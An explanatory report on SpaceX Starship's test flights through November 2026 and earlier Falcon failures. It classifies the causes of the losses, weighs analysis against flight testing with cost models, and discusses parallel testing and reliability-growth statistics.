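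| 6 | 19 November 2024 | V1 | Catch another booster; relight a ship engine in space | SpaceX sent the booster to the sea; relight worked; ship splashed down under control |
| 7 | 16 January 2025 | V2 | First V2 ship; release ten dummy satellites | Second booster catch; ship lost during the climb |
| 8 | 6 March 2025 | V2 | Release four dummy satellites | Third booster catch; ship lost during the climb |
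| 9 | 27 May 2025 | V2 | Refly a booster; release eight dummy satellites | Booster lost before splashdown; ship reached space, released nothing and broke up in re-entry |
| 10 | 26 August 2025 | V2 | Release eight dummy satellites; relight an engine; bring both stages down gently | All done, with damage around the ship's engines |
| 11 | 13 October 2025 | V2 | Repeat with a used booster; practise the turn towards a launch site | All done |
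| 12 | 22 May 2026 | V3 | First V3 rocket, from a new pad; release 22 satellites, 20 of them dummies | Ship released them and splashed down under control but skipped its engine relight; booster hit the water fast |
| 13 | 24 July 2026 | V3 | Release 20 real Starlink satellites short of orbit | Ship did so and survived splashdown; booster hit the water fast |
| 14 | 28 September 2026 | V3 | Reach orbit and deliver 26 working satellites | First orbit and first working payload; both stages splashed down under control |
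| 15 | 13–14 November 2026 | V3 | Deliver 26 satellites; catch both stages | First ship catch, after 14 orbits; booster diverted to the sea |

The table gives the ship's block because people label the boosters differently. *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (Dinner, 2026) calls all three recovered boosters V1, although two of them launched V2 ships.

The last three V1 ships splashed down under control, but after the change to V2, SpaceX lost three ships in a row. V3 was a more thorough redesign, yet all four of its ships have come down under control. Its boosters did worse, with hard impacts on the first two flights. The record is too short to tell how many vehicles SpaceX usually loses when it introduces a new block.

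Unlike a Falcon 9 booster, Super Heavy has no landing legs. It flies back to the launch tower and hovers between two large mechanical arms, which close around it. Catching the booster this way saves the weight of legs and puts it back where crews can lift it onto the pad. But a crash there could wreck the tower and stop launches for months, so SpaceX is more cautious about risking the tower than about losing a vehicle. On Flight 6, the flight after the first catch, the booster did not meet all the criteria for a return, and the flight director let it come down in the Gulf of Mexico, according to ABC News' *SpaceX launches giant Starship rocket, but passes up catching it*.

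The first ship catch took longer to achieve. *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time* (Boyle, 2026) reported that Ship 42 lifted off on 13 November 2026, circled the Earth 14 times and came back to the same tower 22.5 hours after launch. No ship had returned to solid ground intact since SN15 in 2021. SpaceX has yet to recover both stages from one flight.

### Stopping short of orbit

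On Flights 1 to 13, SpaceX deliberately kept the ship just below the speed needed for a lasting orbit. The ship re-entered the atmosphere over a remote stretch of ocean without needing another engine firing, usually about an hour after launch. If it lost power or control, it would still come down roughly in the area SpaceX had warned boats and aircraft to avoid.

A disabled ship in orbit would be more dangerous. It could circle for days or weeks until the thin upper air slowed it down, and then more than 100 tonnes of steel could fall almost anywhere beneath its path. To make a controlled return from orbit, a ship has to relight an engine to slow down, and no Starship had relit an engine in space before Flight 6. On Flight 9 the ship leaked propellant and lost control, but its path already led to the Indian Ocean, and it broke up there.

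This precaution limited SpaceX in two ways. First, it could not deliver satellites to orbit. Flight 13 carried 20 Starlink V3 satellites, the first of a model too large for Falcon 9 to launch. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to deploy first Starlink V3 satellites on suborbital Starship-Super Heavy flight* (2026) described the mission beforehand as suborbital, and SpaceX tested all 20 satellites briefly and let them burn up. Second, a ship on its way to the Indian Ocean could not return to Texas, so SpaceX could not try to catch a ship until it was ready to send one to orbit.

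Flight 14 changed the economics of testing because it was the first Starship flight to put cargo into service. One of the ship's engines shut down early, but it reached orbit and released 26 working satellites. SpaceX then ended the flight after almost two orbits instead of the planned six. According to SpaceX figures quoted by Dinner, the next load, on Flight 15, added as much internet capacity as ten Falcon 9 launches carrying the previous satellite model. SpaceX now uses Starship flights both to deliver cargo and to test recovery, much as it did with Falcon 9 in 2013. However, Falcon 9 was already carrying cargo when SpaceX began practising landings, whereas Starship flew 13 times before it put anything into service.

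### How people count successes

The usual public count is ten successes and five failures, with Flights 1, 2, 7, 8 and 9 as the failures. It depends mainly on what happened to the ship and its cargo. Other standards give very different results for the same flights:

| Standard | Flights that meet it | Total of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| The ship's engines took it to its planned path | 3 to 6 and 9 to 15 | 11 |
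| The usual public count | 3 to 6 and 10 to 15 | 10 |
| Both stages came down under control | 4, 5, 6, 10, 11, 14, 15 | 7 |
| The tower caught at least one stage | 5, 7, 8, 15 | 4 |
| The tower caught both stages | None | 0 |

Flight 3 usually counts as a success, although SpaceX lost both stages. Two of the three booster catches happened on flights that count as failures.

SpaceX judges a flight by what it set out to learn. It called Flight 1 a success because the rocket cleared the pad. Musk had said beforehand that clearing the pad without destroying it would be enough, but the engines tore up the concrete beneath them and damaged the launch mount and nearby propellant tanks. In 2021 the company also called SN10's landing successful, even though the ship exploded eight minutes later. It acknowledged only later that low engine thrust had made the ship land too hard.

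The FAA decides whether a flight requires a mishap investigation, not whether it succeeded, so a flight that achieves its main aims can still need one. The clearest example is Flight 12, which Musk called "epic", according to Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026). Most of the planned work in space went well, but the booster's engines failed on the way back, and the FAA had to close a mishap investigation before Flight 13 could go ahead, as Aviation Week's *SpaceX Gears Up For Starship Flight Test July 16* (2026) reports. The ship also exploded after splashdown, which SpaceX had expected, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight* (2026).

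Reporters sometimes disagree about what happened on a flight, as well as what to call it. After Flight 15, Dinner wrote that the booster had made a controlled splashdown. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit, caught by launch pad arms* (2026), said that it had exploded and left wreckage in the Gulf. Both could be right, since a booster can land gently on the water, then topple and burst. Explanations for the missed catch also differed. Boyle mentioned a fuel-system alarm, while Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Catches a Starship*, wrote that the guidance system had detected that the booster was out of position. SpaceX was still investigating.

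SpaceX's standard is reasonable for a test programme, because engineers can still learn what they wanted to know from a flight that destroys the rocket. It is also easy to abuse, since a company can call almost any flight a success if it sets a low enough aim or chooses the aim afterwards. The usual count is more useful to customers, and the last row of the table is the relevant one for estimating what a fully reusable Starship will cost.

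### The flight-rate targets

SpaceX has flown Starship much less often than its leaders predicted. On 28 September 2019, Musk said he wanted to reach orbit in less than six months, but Starship took exactly seven years.

In November 2024, after four flights that year, Starbase's general manager, Kathy Lueders, said that SpaceX hoped for as many as 25 in 2025, but it flew five. Lueders also hoped to catch a ship within about six months. Flying's *Starship's 11th Test Flight Marks New Era for SpaceX Rocket* gives the target as May 2025, so the catch came about 18 months late. The forecasts depended at least on V2 working well from the start, but SpaceX lost the first three V2 ships in flight and a fourth on the test stand.

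Starship flew twice in 2023, four times in 2024, five times in 2025 and four times in 2026 up to mid-November. That is a high rate for an experimental rocket of this size, but it has not accelerated steadily as SpaceX forecast, and it is far below the thousands of launches a year that Musk eventually wants.

Starship Flight 16 had not launched as of 7 December 2026. According to *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours* (Lausson, 2026), SpaceX had just released video of a static fire of all six of the ship's engines and was aiming to launch on 16 December at the earliest. A launch that day would come 33 days after Flight 15, the shortest gap yet between two Starship flights, and would bring the total for 2026 to five, the same as in 2025.

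## What the failures taught and whether analysis could have found it

After most of its failures, SpaceX has been able to identify the part that broke and change it. It is harder to tell whether the company had to lose a vehicle to find the fault. If engineers could have found it by analysis, the flight was an expensive substitute. Otherwise, an analysis-first team would probably have met the same fault later, perhaps with a crew aboard.

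### Four kinds of missing knowledge

Failures fall into four rough classes, depending on what the engineers lacked beforehand.

An *accepted risk* is a hazard that someone at the company had already identified, but managers flew anyway because they thought it was unlikely to matter or because they could tolerate losing the vehicle.

A *missed warning* is a fault that better analysis could have revealed from test results, documents or physics that the engineers already had.

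A *flight effect* is a load, temperature or interaction that first appears when a complete vehicle runs in real conditions, including a countdown with full tanks. Engineers can often reproduce one on the ground afterwards, because they then know which conditions to set up.

A *defect* is a part in worse condition than its drawing calls for, because of how someone made, stored, inspected or handled it.

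SpaceX investigates its own failures, and the FAA oversees the investigation if the flight was licensed. After Starship's first flight, investigators used a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the loss and branches into everything that could have caused it, according to the FAA (2023) letter closing the case. Investigators use flight data to rule out branches, and what remains is considered the most probable cause. Outsiders can rarely check the result. The FAA gave Vogell and Philip (2026) only a heavily redacted copy of the mishap report on the 2025 explosion they covered in *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*.

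### Falcon: a nut, a tank, a timer, a strut and a bottle

The first Falcon 1 caught fire in 2006 because an aluminium nut on a fuel line had corroded in the salty air of a Pacific island and cracked. Musk blamed a technician who had worked on the line the day before, until investigators found the corrosion. SpaceX switched to stainless steel nuts and, because the leak had begun before liftoff, added automatic checks to the countdown. The failure came from a defect, although metals handbooks warn that salt corrodes aluminium.

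On the second flight, in 2007, the two stages bumped as they separated. The upper stage steered hard to get back on course, which made the liquid oxygen slosh in its tank. The sloshing then synchronized with the engine's steering, so each correction made it worse. The stage began to corkscrew, which moved the propellant away from the tank's outlet and starved the engine.

Baffles, plates inside a tank that break up this motion, would probably have prevented it. SpaceX had left them out of that tank but later added them. Musk has said that slosh was eleventh on the company's list of risks and that engineers had concentrated on the top ten. They had also simulated slosh, and the steering system seemed able to handle it, but the simulation didn't include a bump at separation.

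The third flight failed in 2008 because the first stage was still producing a little thrust when the stages separated, so it ran into the upper stage. SpaceX's new engine was cooled by fuel running through channels in its walls. After shutdown, leftover fuel in the channels kept burning and held the combustion chamber at about 10 pounds per square inch. The effect was barely noticeable on the test stand, where the surrounding air presses at nearly 15 pounds per square inch, but in space there is no air pressure to counter it. Thrust in a vacuum is roughly proportional to chamber pressure, so the leftover thrust would have been about 1 per cent of full thrust, enough to move a nearly empty stage.

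This failure seems better labeled a "missed warning" than a flight effect. SpaceX's engineers knew that the new engine would keep producing thrust for longer after shutdown, but they allowed too little time for it, and the calculation they needed was short. SpaceX presented the problem as something its ground tests could not show. The fix was to wait longer before separation.

In June 2015, a Falcon 9 carrying cargo for NASA broke up 139 seconds after launch. Its upper stage kept bottles of helium inside the liquid oxygen tank. Each bottle is lighter than the oxygen it displaces, so it pulls upward on the strut that holds it down, and the pull grows as the rocket accelerates. SpaceX concluded that one of these steel struts had snapped at about a fifth of its rated load. The bottle broke free and the tank burst. SpaceX then tested thousands of struts from stock and found a few that failed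 far below their rating. It changed the design and began testing each strut individually.

SpaceX blamed the failure on a defective strut from a supplier. NASA, in a review it summarised publicly in 2018, called the choice of part a design error. SpaceX had used an industrial-grade casting in a critical place, in extreme cold, without adequate screening, and had disregarded the manufacturer's advice to allow a safety factor of four. By SpaceX's figures, the strut was carrying only a fifth of its rated load, so that safety factor alone might not have saved the rocket. Engineers should still have recognised from the advice that castings of this grade vary a lot.

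The helium tank that exploded on the pad in 2016 failed differently, after oxygen became trapped in buckles in its liner, under the carbon-fibre wrapping. SpaceX had been loading helium so cold that it could freeze the oxygen, which made trapping more likely. Engineers knew that carbon fibre burns well in oxygen, but they do not seem to have known about the buckles or the frozen oxygen until they investigated. This therefore counts as a flight effect, although the rocket was still on the ground.

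### Starship's first three flights

Of these failures, the damage to the pad at the first Starship launch is the clearest case of an accepted risk. The pad had no trench or water system to absorb the exhaust, and Musk had written in 2020 that doing without a flame diverter "could turn out to be a mistake". SpaceX was already making a water-cooled steel plate to go under the rocket, but it was not ready. The company expected the concrete to survive one launch because a static fire at about half thrust had left it in acceptable condition, but the foundation broke up.

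The rocket itself also failed. SpaceX said that leaking propellant fed fires at the base of the booster, which cut the connection to the main flight computer. The automatic safety system then triggered self-destruction, but the rocket took far too long to break up. The FAA's letter lists 63 corrective actions for these failures. Besides hardware redesigns, they include more design reviews, more analysis of safety-critical parts and tighter control over changes, all familiar practices in NASA projects.

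On Flight 2, all 33 booster engines ran for the whole climb. After the stages separated, the booster began relighting engines for the trip back, and one exploded, destroying the booster. SpaceX traced the explosion to blocked filters in the liquid oxygen supply. If liquid reaches an engine's pump at too low a pressure, the pump can run partly dry and overspeed or break. In its account, SpaceX did not explain what had blocked the filters. Independent observers suspected ice, because they thought SpaceX was pressurising the oxygen tank with engine exhaust that contained water vapour. If so, a chemist could have predicted the ice from the ingredients, though perhaps not how much would reach the filters after the booster flipped over.

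The ship on Flight 2 carried extra liquid oxygen to simulate the weight of a payload. When it vented that oxygen near the end of its climb, a leak in the tail led to fires that cut communication between its flight computers, and the engines shut down.

SpaceX improved the filtering, but on Flight 3 the filters blocked again and six of the booster's engines shut down early on the way back. SpaceX had knowingly flown with a partial remedy, so the second blockage looks like an accepted risk. For Flight 4 it put more filtering hardware inside the tank, and that booster reached the water under control. The Flight 3 ship broke up during re-entry because it was rolling, most likely after the valves for its roll thrusters clogged. SpaceX added more thrusters and valves that resist blockage.

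### Three V2 ships

Vibration broke the plumbing in the first V2 ship during Flight 7. In a statement quoted in FOX 4's *FAA closes investigation of January SpaceX Starship explosion*, SpaceX blamed a "harmonic response several times stronger in flight than had been seen during testing". Propellant leaked into the "attic", the space between the oxygen tank and the engines, faster than the vents could clear it, and caught fire.

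A harmonic response, or resonance, builds up when something shakes a part at the frequency at which it naturally vibrates. In a simple model, the movement at resonance is larger than under the same steady force by a factor of

amplification = 1 ÷ (2 × damping ratio)

The damping ratio describes how quickly a vibration dies away. A ratio of 2 per cent gives an amplification of 25, and half a per cent gives 100. Engineers can usually calculate a pipe's frequency fairly well, but they often have to measure its damping, which changes with the joints and the liquid around the pipe. An analyst who had every dimension right but assumed 2 per cent damping when the true figure was half a per cent would predict a quarter of the true movement. It is not public whether SpaceX made this error, but it shows how a careful prediction can still be wrong by "several times".

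SpaceX fired the next ship's engines on the ground for much longer than usual, at several thrust levels, to recreate the vibration. According to Scientific American's *Can SpaceX Solve Its ‘Exploding Starships’ Problem?* (2025), the company also strengthened the fuel lines and fitted the attic with vents and a nitrogen purge, which pushes out oxygen and fuel vapour before they can burn.

Flight 8 failed at a similar point anyway. In *FAA Closes One Starship Mishap Report, Another Still Pending*, Klotz quotes the FAA's probable cause as "a hardware failure in one of the Raptor engines". SpaceX said that propellants had mixed and ignited where they shouldn't have. Shepardson reported for Reuters that SpaceX identified eight corrective actions and that the FAA verified them before Flight 9. They included tightening key joints in the engines. The published wording does not show whether any loose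 or weak joint was defective or had been sound until vibration loosened it.

The Flight 9 ship got through its climb but lost control in space after a fuel tank *diffuser* broke. Starship feeds warm methane gas back into its fuel tank to keep up the pressure as the tank empties, and the diffuser spreads this gas so that it doesn't blast the liquid or the tank wall. According to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX schedules 10th test flight for Starship, details recent setbacks* (2025), sensors in the nose detected rising methane about three minutes into the ship's burn. Two minutes later, pressure began to fall in the tank and rise in the nose. The ship still reached its planned speed, but then gas escaping from the nose pushed it off balance, the pressure jammed the payload door, and liquid methane appeared inside the nose.

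This is the best-documented flight effect on the list, because SpaceX's analysis had predicted no failure. Engineers then recreated the break on a test stand in Texas using conditions measured in flight. They redesigned the diffuser to reduce strain, and SpaceX says they ran the new one for more than ten times its expected life.

SpaceX accepted the risk of losing the Flight 9 booster. It flew the booster down at a steeper angle to the airflow to see how much drag it could use, and kept it over the sea in case it failed. The forces were higher than predicted and probably broke the large pipe that carries methane down through the booster. Clark (2025), in *SpaceX reveals why the last two Starships failed*, wrote that engineers seemed to have found the limit. Later boosters of that version flew at a gentler angle.

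### Losses on the ground in 2025

Ship 36 exploded on its test stand that June while crews were loading propellant. SpaceX blamed a damaged fibre-wrapped nitrogen bottle in the payload bay, and said inspectors either could not detect the damage or had not looked for it thoroughly enough. The Space Review's *Back in the win column* (2025) adds that the bottle burst below its rated pressure. SpaceX lowered the working pressure, added inspections and proof tests before loading propellant, developed a new way to look for internal damage, and covered the bottles.

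SpaceX thus lost two vehicles to wrapped pressure bottles, nine years apart. The second loss does not show that the company forgot a lesson from the first. SpaceX said that Starship's bottles have nothing in common with Falcon 9's, according to ClickOrlando's *Pressurized tank failure?* (2025), and the mechanisms differ. Trapped oxygen caused the 2016 failure, while the 2025 bottle held nitrogen and probably had a damaged shell or wrapping. The general lesson that applies to both is that a bottle like this can destroy a rocket and needs better inspection than it got.

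Booster 18 split open in November 2025 during a pressure test of its gas systems, with no propellant aboard. SpaceX described the test in its statement at the time but gave no cause.

### V3 boosters

During hot staging, SpaceX uses the exhaust from the ship's engines to flip the booster in a chosen direction, which saves fuel. On Flight 12, small differences in how the ship's engines started made the booster flip about 90 degrees away from the intended direction. Five of the booster's 33 engines then failed to relight, the burn back towards Texas ended early, and the booster hit the sea at high speed.

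Flying Magazine's *SpaceX Targets Starship Return to Form on Flight 13* (2026) reports that the FAA accepted heat effects on parts of the propulsion system and incorrect engine alarm settings as the probable root causes. An alarm shuts down an engine when a reading crosses a limit, so a wrong limit can shut down a healthy engine or leave a failing one running. The heat damage occurred when the ship lit its engines above the booster, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026). SpaceX changed the start-up sequence, the hardware and the alarms.

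The heat and the misdirected flip seem to be problems that only a flight could reveal, because no test stand in use can light a ship's engines on top of a booster at the edge of space. But someone chose the alarm settings, and a reviewer with data from earlier engine firings might have questioned them.

On Flight 13 the booster flipped correctly and flew back, which suggests the changes worked. It failed at the next step, when thirteen engines should have slowed it for splashdown. Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026) says eight failed to restart properly, while SpacePolicyOnline's *Successful Flight for Starship IFT-13* says only eight ignited. Neither article gives a cause.

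The Flight 14 booster came down gently even though it relit only 31 of 33 engines for the trip back and 11 of 13 for landing, according to the SpaceX summary in David (2026), *SpaceX Report*. The Flight 15 booster's missed catch is not really comparable with the other losses, because SpaceX had planned for it. Company spokesperson Dan Huot called the diversion to the sea a "contingency landing" in Malik (2026), *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' catch*.

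### The count

Sixteen of these losses have a stated cause specific enough to classify. The losses of the Flight 1 rocket, Booster 18 and the Flight 13 booster do not.

| Loss | Best guess | Could also be |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1, first flight: corroded nut | Defect | Missed warning |
| Falcon 1, second flight: slosh | Accepted risk | Missed warning |
| Falcon 1, third flight: leftover thrust | Missed warning | Flight effect |
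| Falcon 9, 2015: strut | Defect | Missed warning |
| Falcon 9, 2016: helium tank | Flight effect | Missed warning |
| Starship Flight 1: launch pad | Accepted risk | – |
| Flight 2 booster: blocked filters | Flight effect | Missed warning |
| Flight 2 ship: leak while venting | Flight effect | Missed warning |
| Flight 3 booster: filters again | Accepted risk | Flight effect |
| Flight 3 ship: clogged valves | Flight effect | Missed warning |
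| Flight 7 ship: vibration | Flight effect | Missed warning |
| Flight 8 ship: engine hardware | Defect | Flight effect |
| Flight 9 ship: diffuser | Flight effect | – |
| Flight 9 booster: steep descent | Accepted risk | – |
| Ship 36: damaged nitrogen bottle | Defect | – |
| Flight 12 booster: heat, alarms | Flight effect | Missed warning |

Only four of the sixteen are secure. Moving the other twelve changes the picture a great deal:

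| Class | Best guess | Lowest | Highest | If each doubtful case is a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted risk | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Missed warning | 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Flight effect | 7 | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

The best guess is that seven of the sixteen faults needed something close to a flight to expose them and only one was already evident in existing data, which favours SpaceX's way of working. A sceptic could argue that analysts should have caught ten of the sixteen. Both readings fit the published causes, which are often a single sentence long. An outsider cannot tell from "clogging of the valves", for example, whether anybody could have predicted the fault.

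The combined number of accepted risks and defects varies less, from three to eight cases. More calculation would not have helped much with most of them. SpaceX already knew that its pad might fail, and a drawing of a nitrogen bottle can't show that someone has knocked it.

The count is also biased, however the faults are sorted, because it includes only those that destroyed something. When an engineer finds a weak bracket on a screen and thickens it, nothing explodes and no agency publishes a cause. SpaceX's analysts may have caught thousands of faults for each one they missed, so the count cannot measure how useful analysis is. It covers only faults that remained after SpaceX had done as much analysis as it chose to do.

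### Why the causes look obvious now

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. People rated an ending as more likely if they had been told it was the real one, and they mostly could not disregard it when he asked them to. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. Accident investigators are very prone to it because they start from the broken part and work backwards, so every clue they find points to the actual failure.

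Before a launch, engineers don't know which danger will cause a failure. SpaceX ranked slosh eleventh on its list of dangers, and hardly anyone remembers the ten above it because they didn't destroy that rocket. To save the flight by analysis, someone would have had to argue for adding weight to fix the eleventh danger, and the same reasoning would have applied to the twelfth.

One safeguard against hindsight is to rely only on what people wrote or did before the loss. Musk's remark about the flame diverter and the manufacturer's advice about the strut both meet that standard, and the advice strengthens the case for calling the strut a missed warning. The diffuser is good evidence that analysis could have missed a failure, since SpaceX tried to predict its behavior and got the wrong answer. Nothing comparable is public for the Flight 2 filters or the Flight 3 valves, so confident claims that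 SpaceX should have known rest mostly on knowing the outcome.

A company that investigates itself may also be tempted in the opposite direction, to call its failures unforeseeable, because that makes it look better. "Stronger in flight than in testing" is a kinder description than "we tested too gently". After Flight 7, SpaceX ran a long static fire to try to recreate the vibration. It could presumably have tried one before the flight, when it had just redesigned the ship's propulsion system, but it is much less clear whether the engineers would have known which thrust levels and hardware to try.

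### Did SpaceX learn from the V2 losses?

Three ships lost in under five months could mean that SpaceX was fixing one fault after another, or that it kept flying a design with a basic flaw. Scientific American argued for a basic flaw while the outcome was still open. All three ships had fuel-system leaks, and two had fires. The article suggested that these problems shared a cause in SpaceX's push for a very light vehicle. SpaceX wants the stage's empty mass to be only 5 per cent of its fuelled mass, while John Dec, an aerospace engineer at Georgia Tech, put the usual figure at around 10 per cent. A ship holding 1,500 tonnes of propellant would then have an empty mass of about 79 tonnes instead of 167, a difference close to the whole payload that SpaceX hopes to carry. Thin, light structures shake more easily, and Dec speculated that shrinkage in the cold might also be cracking them.

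The article also repeated a rumour, supposedly from an insider, that vibration had broken the methane lines on Flight 8 as well. According to the rumour, liquid oxygen around the lines damped the vibration until the tank began to empty. SpaceX insisted that Flight 8 had a different cause and that the changes made after Flight 7 had worked. Nobody has confirmed the rumour, but it would explain why two ships failed at nearly the same moment.

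The next three flights count against a basic flaw in the design. Flight 9 got through the part of the climb where the two previous ships had been lost. Flights 10 and 11 then used the same version, with a new diffuser and other repairs but no new structure, and both ships completed their missions. Two successes are modest evidence. If each ship had still had a 50 per cent chance of failing, both would have succeeded a quarter of the time. At 70 per cent, both would have succeeded only 9 per cent of the time. So the repairs probably made a real difference, and it is unlikely that the design was simply too light to work.

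Fixing each fault can also reduce a rocket's performance. Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who tracks launches, told Scientific American that every added part takes away payload, and that outsiders don't know how much performance the repairs had taken away. V2's flights didn't settle that question, because SpaceX retired it after five flights without sending it to orbit or giving it a full load.

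Repairs can also cause failures. SN8 crashed in 2020 after pressure dropped in its small landing fuel tank. SpaceX then began pressurising that tank with helium, and SN10's engine probably drew in some of it, which would explain the low thrust behind that ship's hard landing. Musk said that he had approved the change and that it "sounded good at the time". The V2 losses do not show this pattern, at least going by the stated causes, because each fault was new and each repair seems to have held.

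Much of what SpaceX learned from the three ships was how to get V2 to do what V1 had already done. V1 ships had survived re-entry three times in 2024. An industry observer told The Space Review that SpaceX seemed to be regressing and making mistakes from much earlier in the programme. The three flights were supposed to test new heat-shield tiles, including one with active cooling, and the fittings for catching a ship. None of the ships reached a controlled re-entry, so by August 2025 SpaceX still had almost no data on the tiles or the fittings. "We're not going to get all of that reentry data," Huot said during Flight 9, as quoted in Scientific American's *SpaceX’s Ninth Starship Test Flight Delivers Mixed Results*. A fault early in a flight prevents all the later tests, so it makes sense to spend extra time on the ground looking for such faults.

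## When a test is worth more than further analysis

Extra work on the ground costs money and time, so at some point a team does better to fly and see what breaks. More analysis before a flight pays only if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > A + D × d

where

- p₀ is the chance that the flight fails if the team launches now;
- p₁ is the chance that it fails if the team does the extra analysis first;
- L is the loss from a failure, including the vehicle, damage on the ground and the time needed to recover;
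- A is the cost of the analysis itself;
- D is the number of days by which the analysis delays the flight;
- d is the cost of each day of delay.

Suppose that 90 days of analysis would cut the chance of failure from 50 to 30 per cent, and that each day of delay costs $2 million.

| | Loss of $100 million (prototype) | Loss of $10 billion (spacecraft) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving, (p₀ − p₁) × L | $20 million | $2 billion |
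| Cost of the delay, D × d | $180 million | $180 million |
| Saving minus delay | −$160 million | $1.82 billion |

The prototype's team should fly now even if the analysis is free, while the spacecraft's team should wait if the analysis costs less than $1.82 billion. When the analysis is free but delays the flight by 90 days, waiting becomes the better choice once the potential loss exceeds $900 million.

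Teams can also stop a study partway. At these prices, another day of analysis has to cut the chance of failure by two percentage points to pay for itself on the prototype, but by only 0.02 points on the spacecraft. Analysts tend to find the easy faults first, so the prototype's team will usually reach its stopping point much sooner.

The hardest quantity to estimate is p₀ − p₁, the amount by which a study would reduce the risk, because a team can't know it exactly without already knowing most of what the study would find. For example, SpaceX's analysts predicted no failure in the diffuser that broke on Flight 9.

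The choice often doesn't depend on exactly what share of failures further analysis would prevent. The best guess is that better analysis of existing data would have prevented one of the 16 SpaceX losses with a known cause, and ten at most. If extra analysis removed a sixteenth of a 50 per cent chance of failure, it would save about $3 million on the prototype and $310 million on the spacecraft. Removing ten sixteenths would save about $31 million and $3.1 billion. In both cases, the saving is less than the $180 million cost of the delay for the prototype and more than that for the spacecraft.

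Analysis causes no delay while the factory is still building the vehicle. The loss from a failed flight can be much larger than the price of the vehicle, because a vehicle that fails during the climb never reaches the planned re-entry tests, and because a public failure harms some organisations more than others. But a failed flight usually exposes a real fault, so the team should subtract from the loss whatever it would have spent to find that fault another way.

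### Testing several designs at once

When engineers don't know which of several designs will work, they can develop more than one. The RAND memorandum *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) worked out when the US Air Force should pay for competing projects. They make most sense when the technical advance is large, the best approach is very uncertain, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. If three independent approaches each have a 30 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 per cent. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) found that backing more approaches is worthwhile when the benefits are larger and each approach is less likely to succeed.

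Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, asked how many candidates to test at the same time. In their model, one of N candidates is the right one, each test costs c, and each round of testing costs w in lost time. A team that tests everything at once saves time but pays for tests it could have skipped. A team that tests one candidate at a time needs fewer tests but more rounds. With ten equally likely candidates, and a cost of $1 million for each test and each round, some possible plans compare as follows:

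| Plan | Average tests | Average rounds | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 5.5 | 5.5 | $11 million |
| All ten at once | 10 | 1 | $11 million |
| Two batches of five | 7.5 | 1.5 | $9 million |
| Batches of four, three, two and one | 6.5 | 2 | $8.5 million |

The last plan is the best one. It follows from the model's formula for the number of batches,

√(1/4 + 2 × N × c ÷ w) − 1/2

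rounded down, with a minimum of one. Here it gives four. More expensive tests lead to more and smaller batches, while slower tests lead to fewer and larger ones.

A launch is an expensive test, which is one reason rocket companies usually fly one vehicle, learn from it and change the next. Cheaper experiments can share a flight. When SpaceX left heat-shield tiles off in several places on one ship, it tested all of those places for the price of a single launch.

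The best approach is less clear when tests are unreliable. In the 1999 working version of their paper, Loch and colleagues conclude that unreliable tests favour parallel testing, because a team learns less by waiting for each result. They state the opposite in the abstract of the published version. Their model also leaves out some of what teams learn. In *Sequential Testing of Product Designs*, Erat and Kavadias (2008) consider tests of one design that also give engineers information about untested designs.

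The same model helps explain why engineers test parts before whole vehicles. Loch and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Herbert Simon, in which a safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief who must get all ten right together faces 100¹⁰ combinations. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in total. An engine on a test stand is like a dial that clicks, because engineers can fix many of its faults without the rest of the rocket. They cannot do this for a fault that depends on several parts together, such as when the ship's engines heat the booster below.

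Thomke and Bell (2001), in *Sequential Testing in Product Development*, weigh the cost of a test, which depends on how realistic it is, against the cost of redesign, which rises as development proceeds. Their analysis supports running cheap, crude tests early instead of waiting for an accurate one.

### How quickly failures become rarer

In 1964, J. T. Duane plotted failures of generators, jet engines and other aircraft equipment that engineers were testing and improving. On logarithmic scales, the average number of failures per hour of testing fell in a roughly straight line. In symbols,

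N(t) = λ × t^β

where N(t) is the expected number of failures up to test time t, λ sets the scale, and β is below 1 if reliability is improving. Engineers call 1 − β the *growth slope*. Crow later turned this pattern into a statistical model, in which failures arrive at random at a rate of λ × β × t^(β − 1).

Early tests bring the largest gains because common faults tend to show up first, according to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015). Later tests mostly find rarer faults, and fixing a rare fault improves the vehicle less.

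Launches are separate trials, so hours of testing are not a good measure for them. The US Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook for weapons developers, gives a version for such cases. The chance that trial number i fails is

λ × i^β − λ × (i − 1)^β

NIST's *Duane plots*, part of an engineering handbook from the US standards institute, puts the growth slope of virtually all improvement programmes between 0.3 and 0.6. For a rocket whose first flight has a 50 per cent chance of failing, those two slopes give very different forecasts:

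| Flight | Chance of failure, slope 0.3 | Chance of failure, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 31% | 16% |
| 5 | 22% | 8% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 100 | 9% | 1.3% |

Even at the better slope, the chance of failure would not fall to 1 in 270 until about the 770th flight.

Teams also use the model to estimate how reliable a system has become. In one example from the Department of Defense handbook, a team tests four successive versions of a system in 68 trials and has 16 failures. The model estimates the chance of failure at 33 per cent for the first version and 19 per cent for the last. The plain average, 24 per cent, is too high for the last version because it includes failures from faults the team has since fixed.

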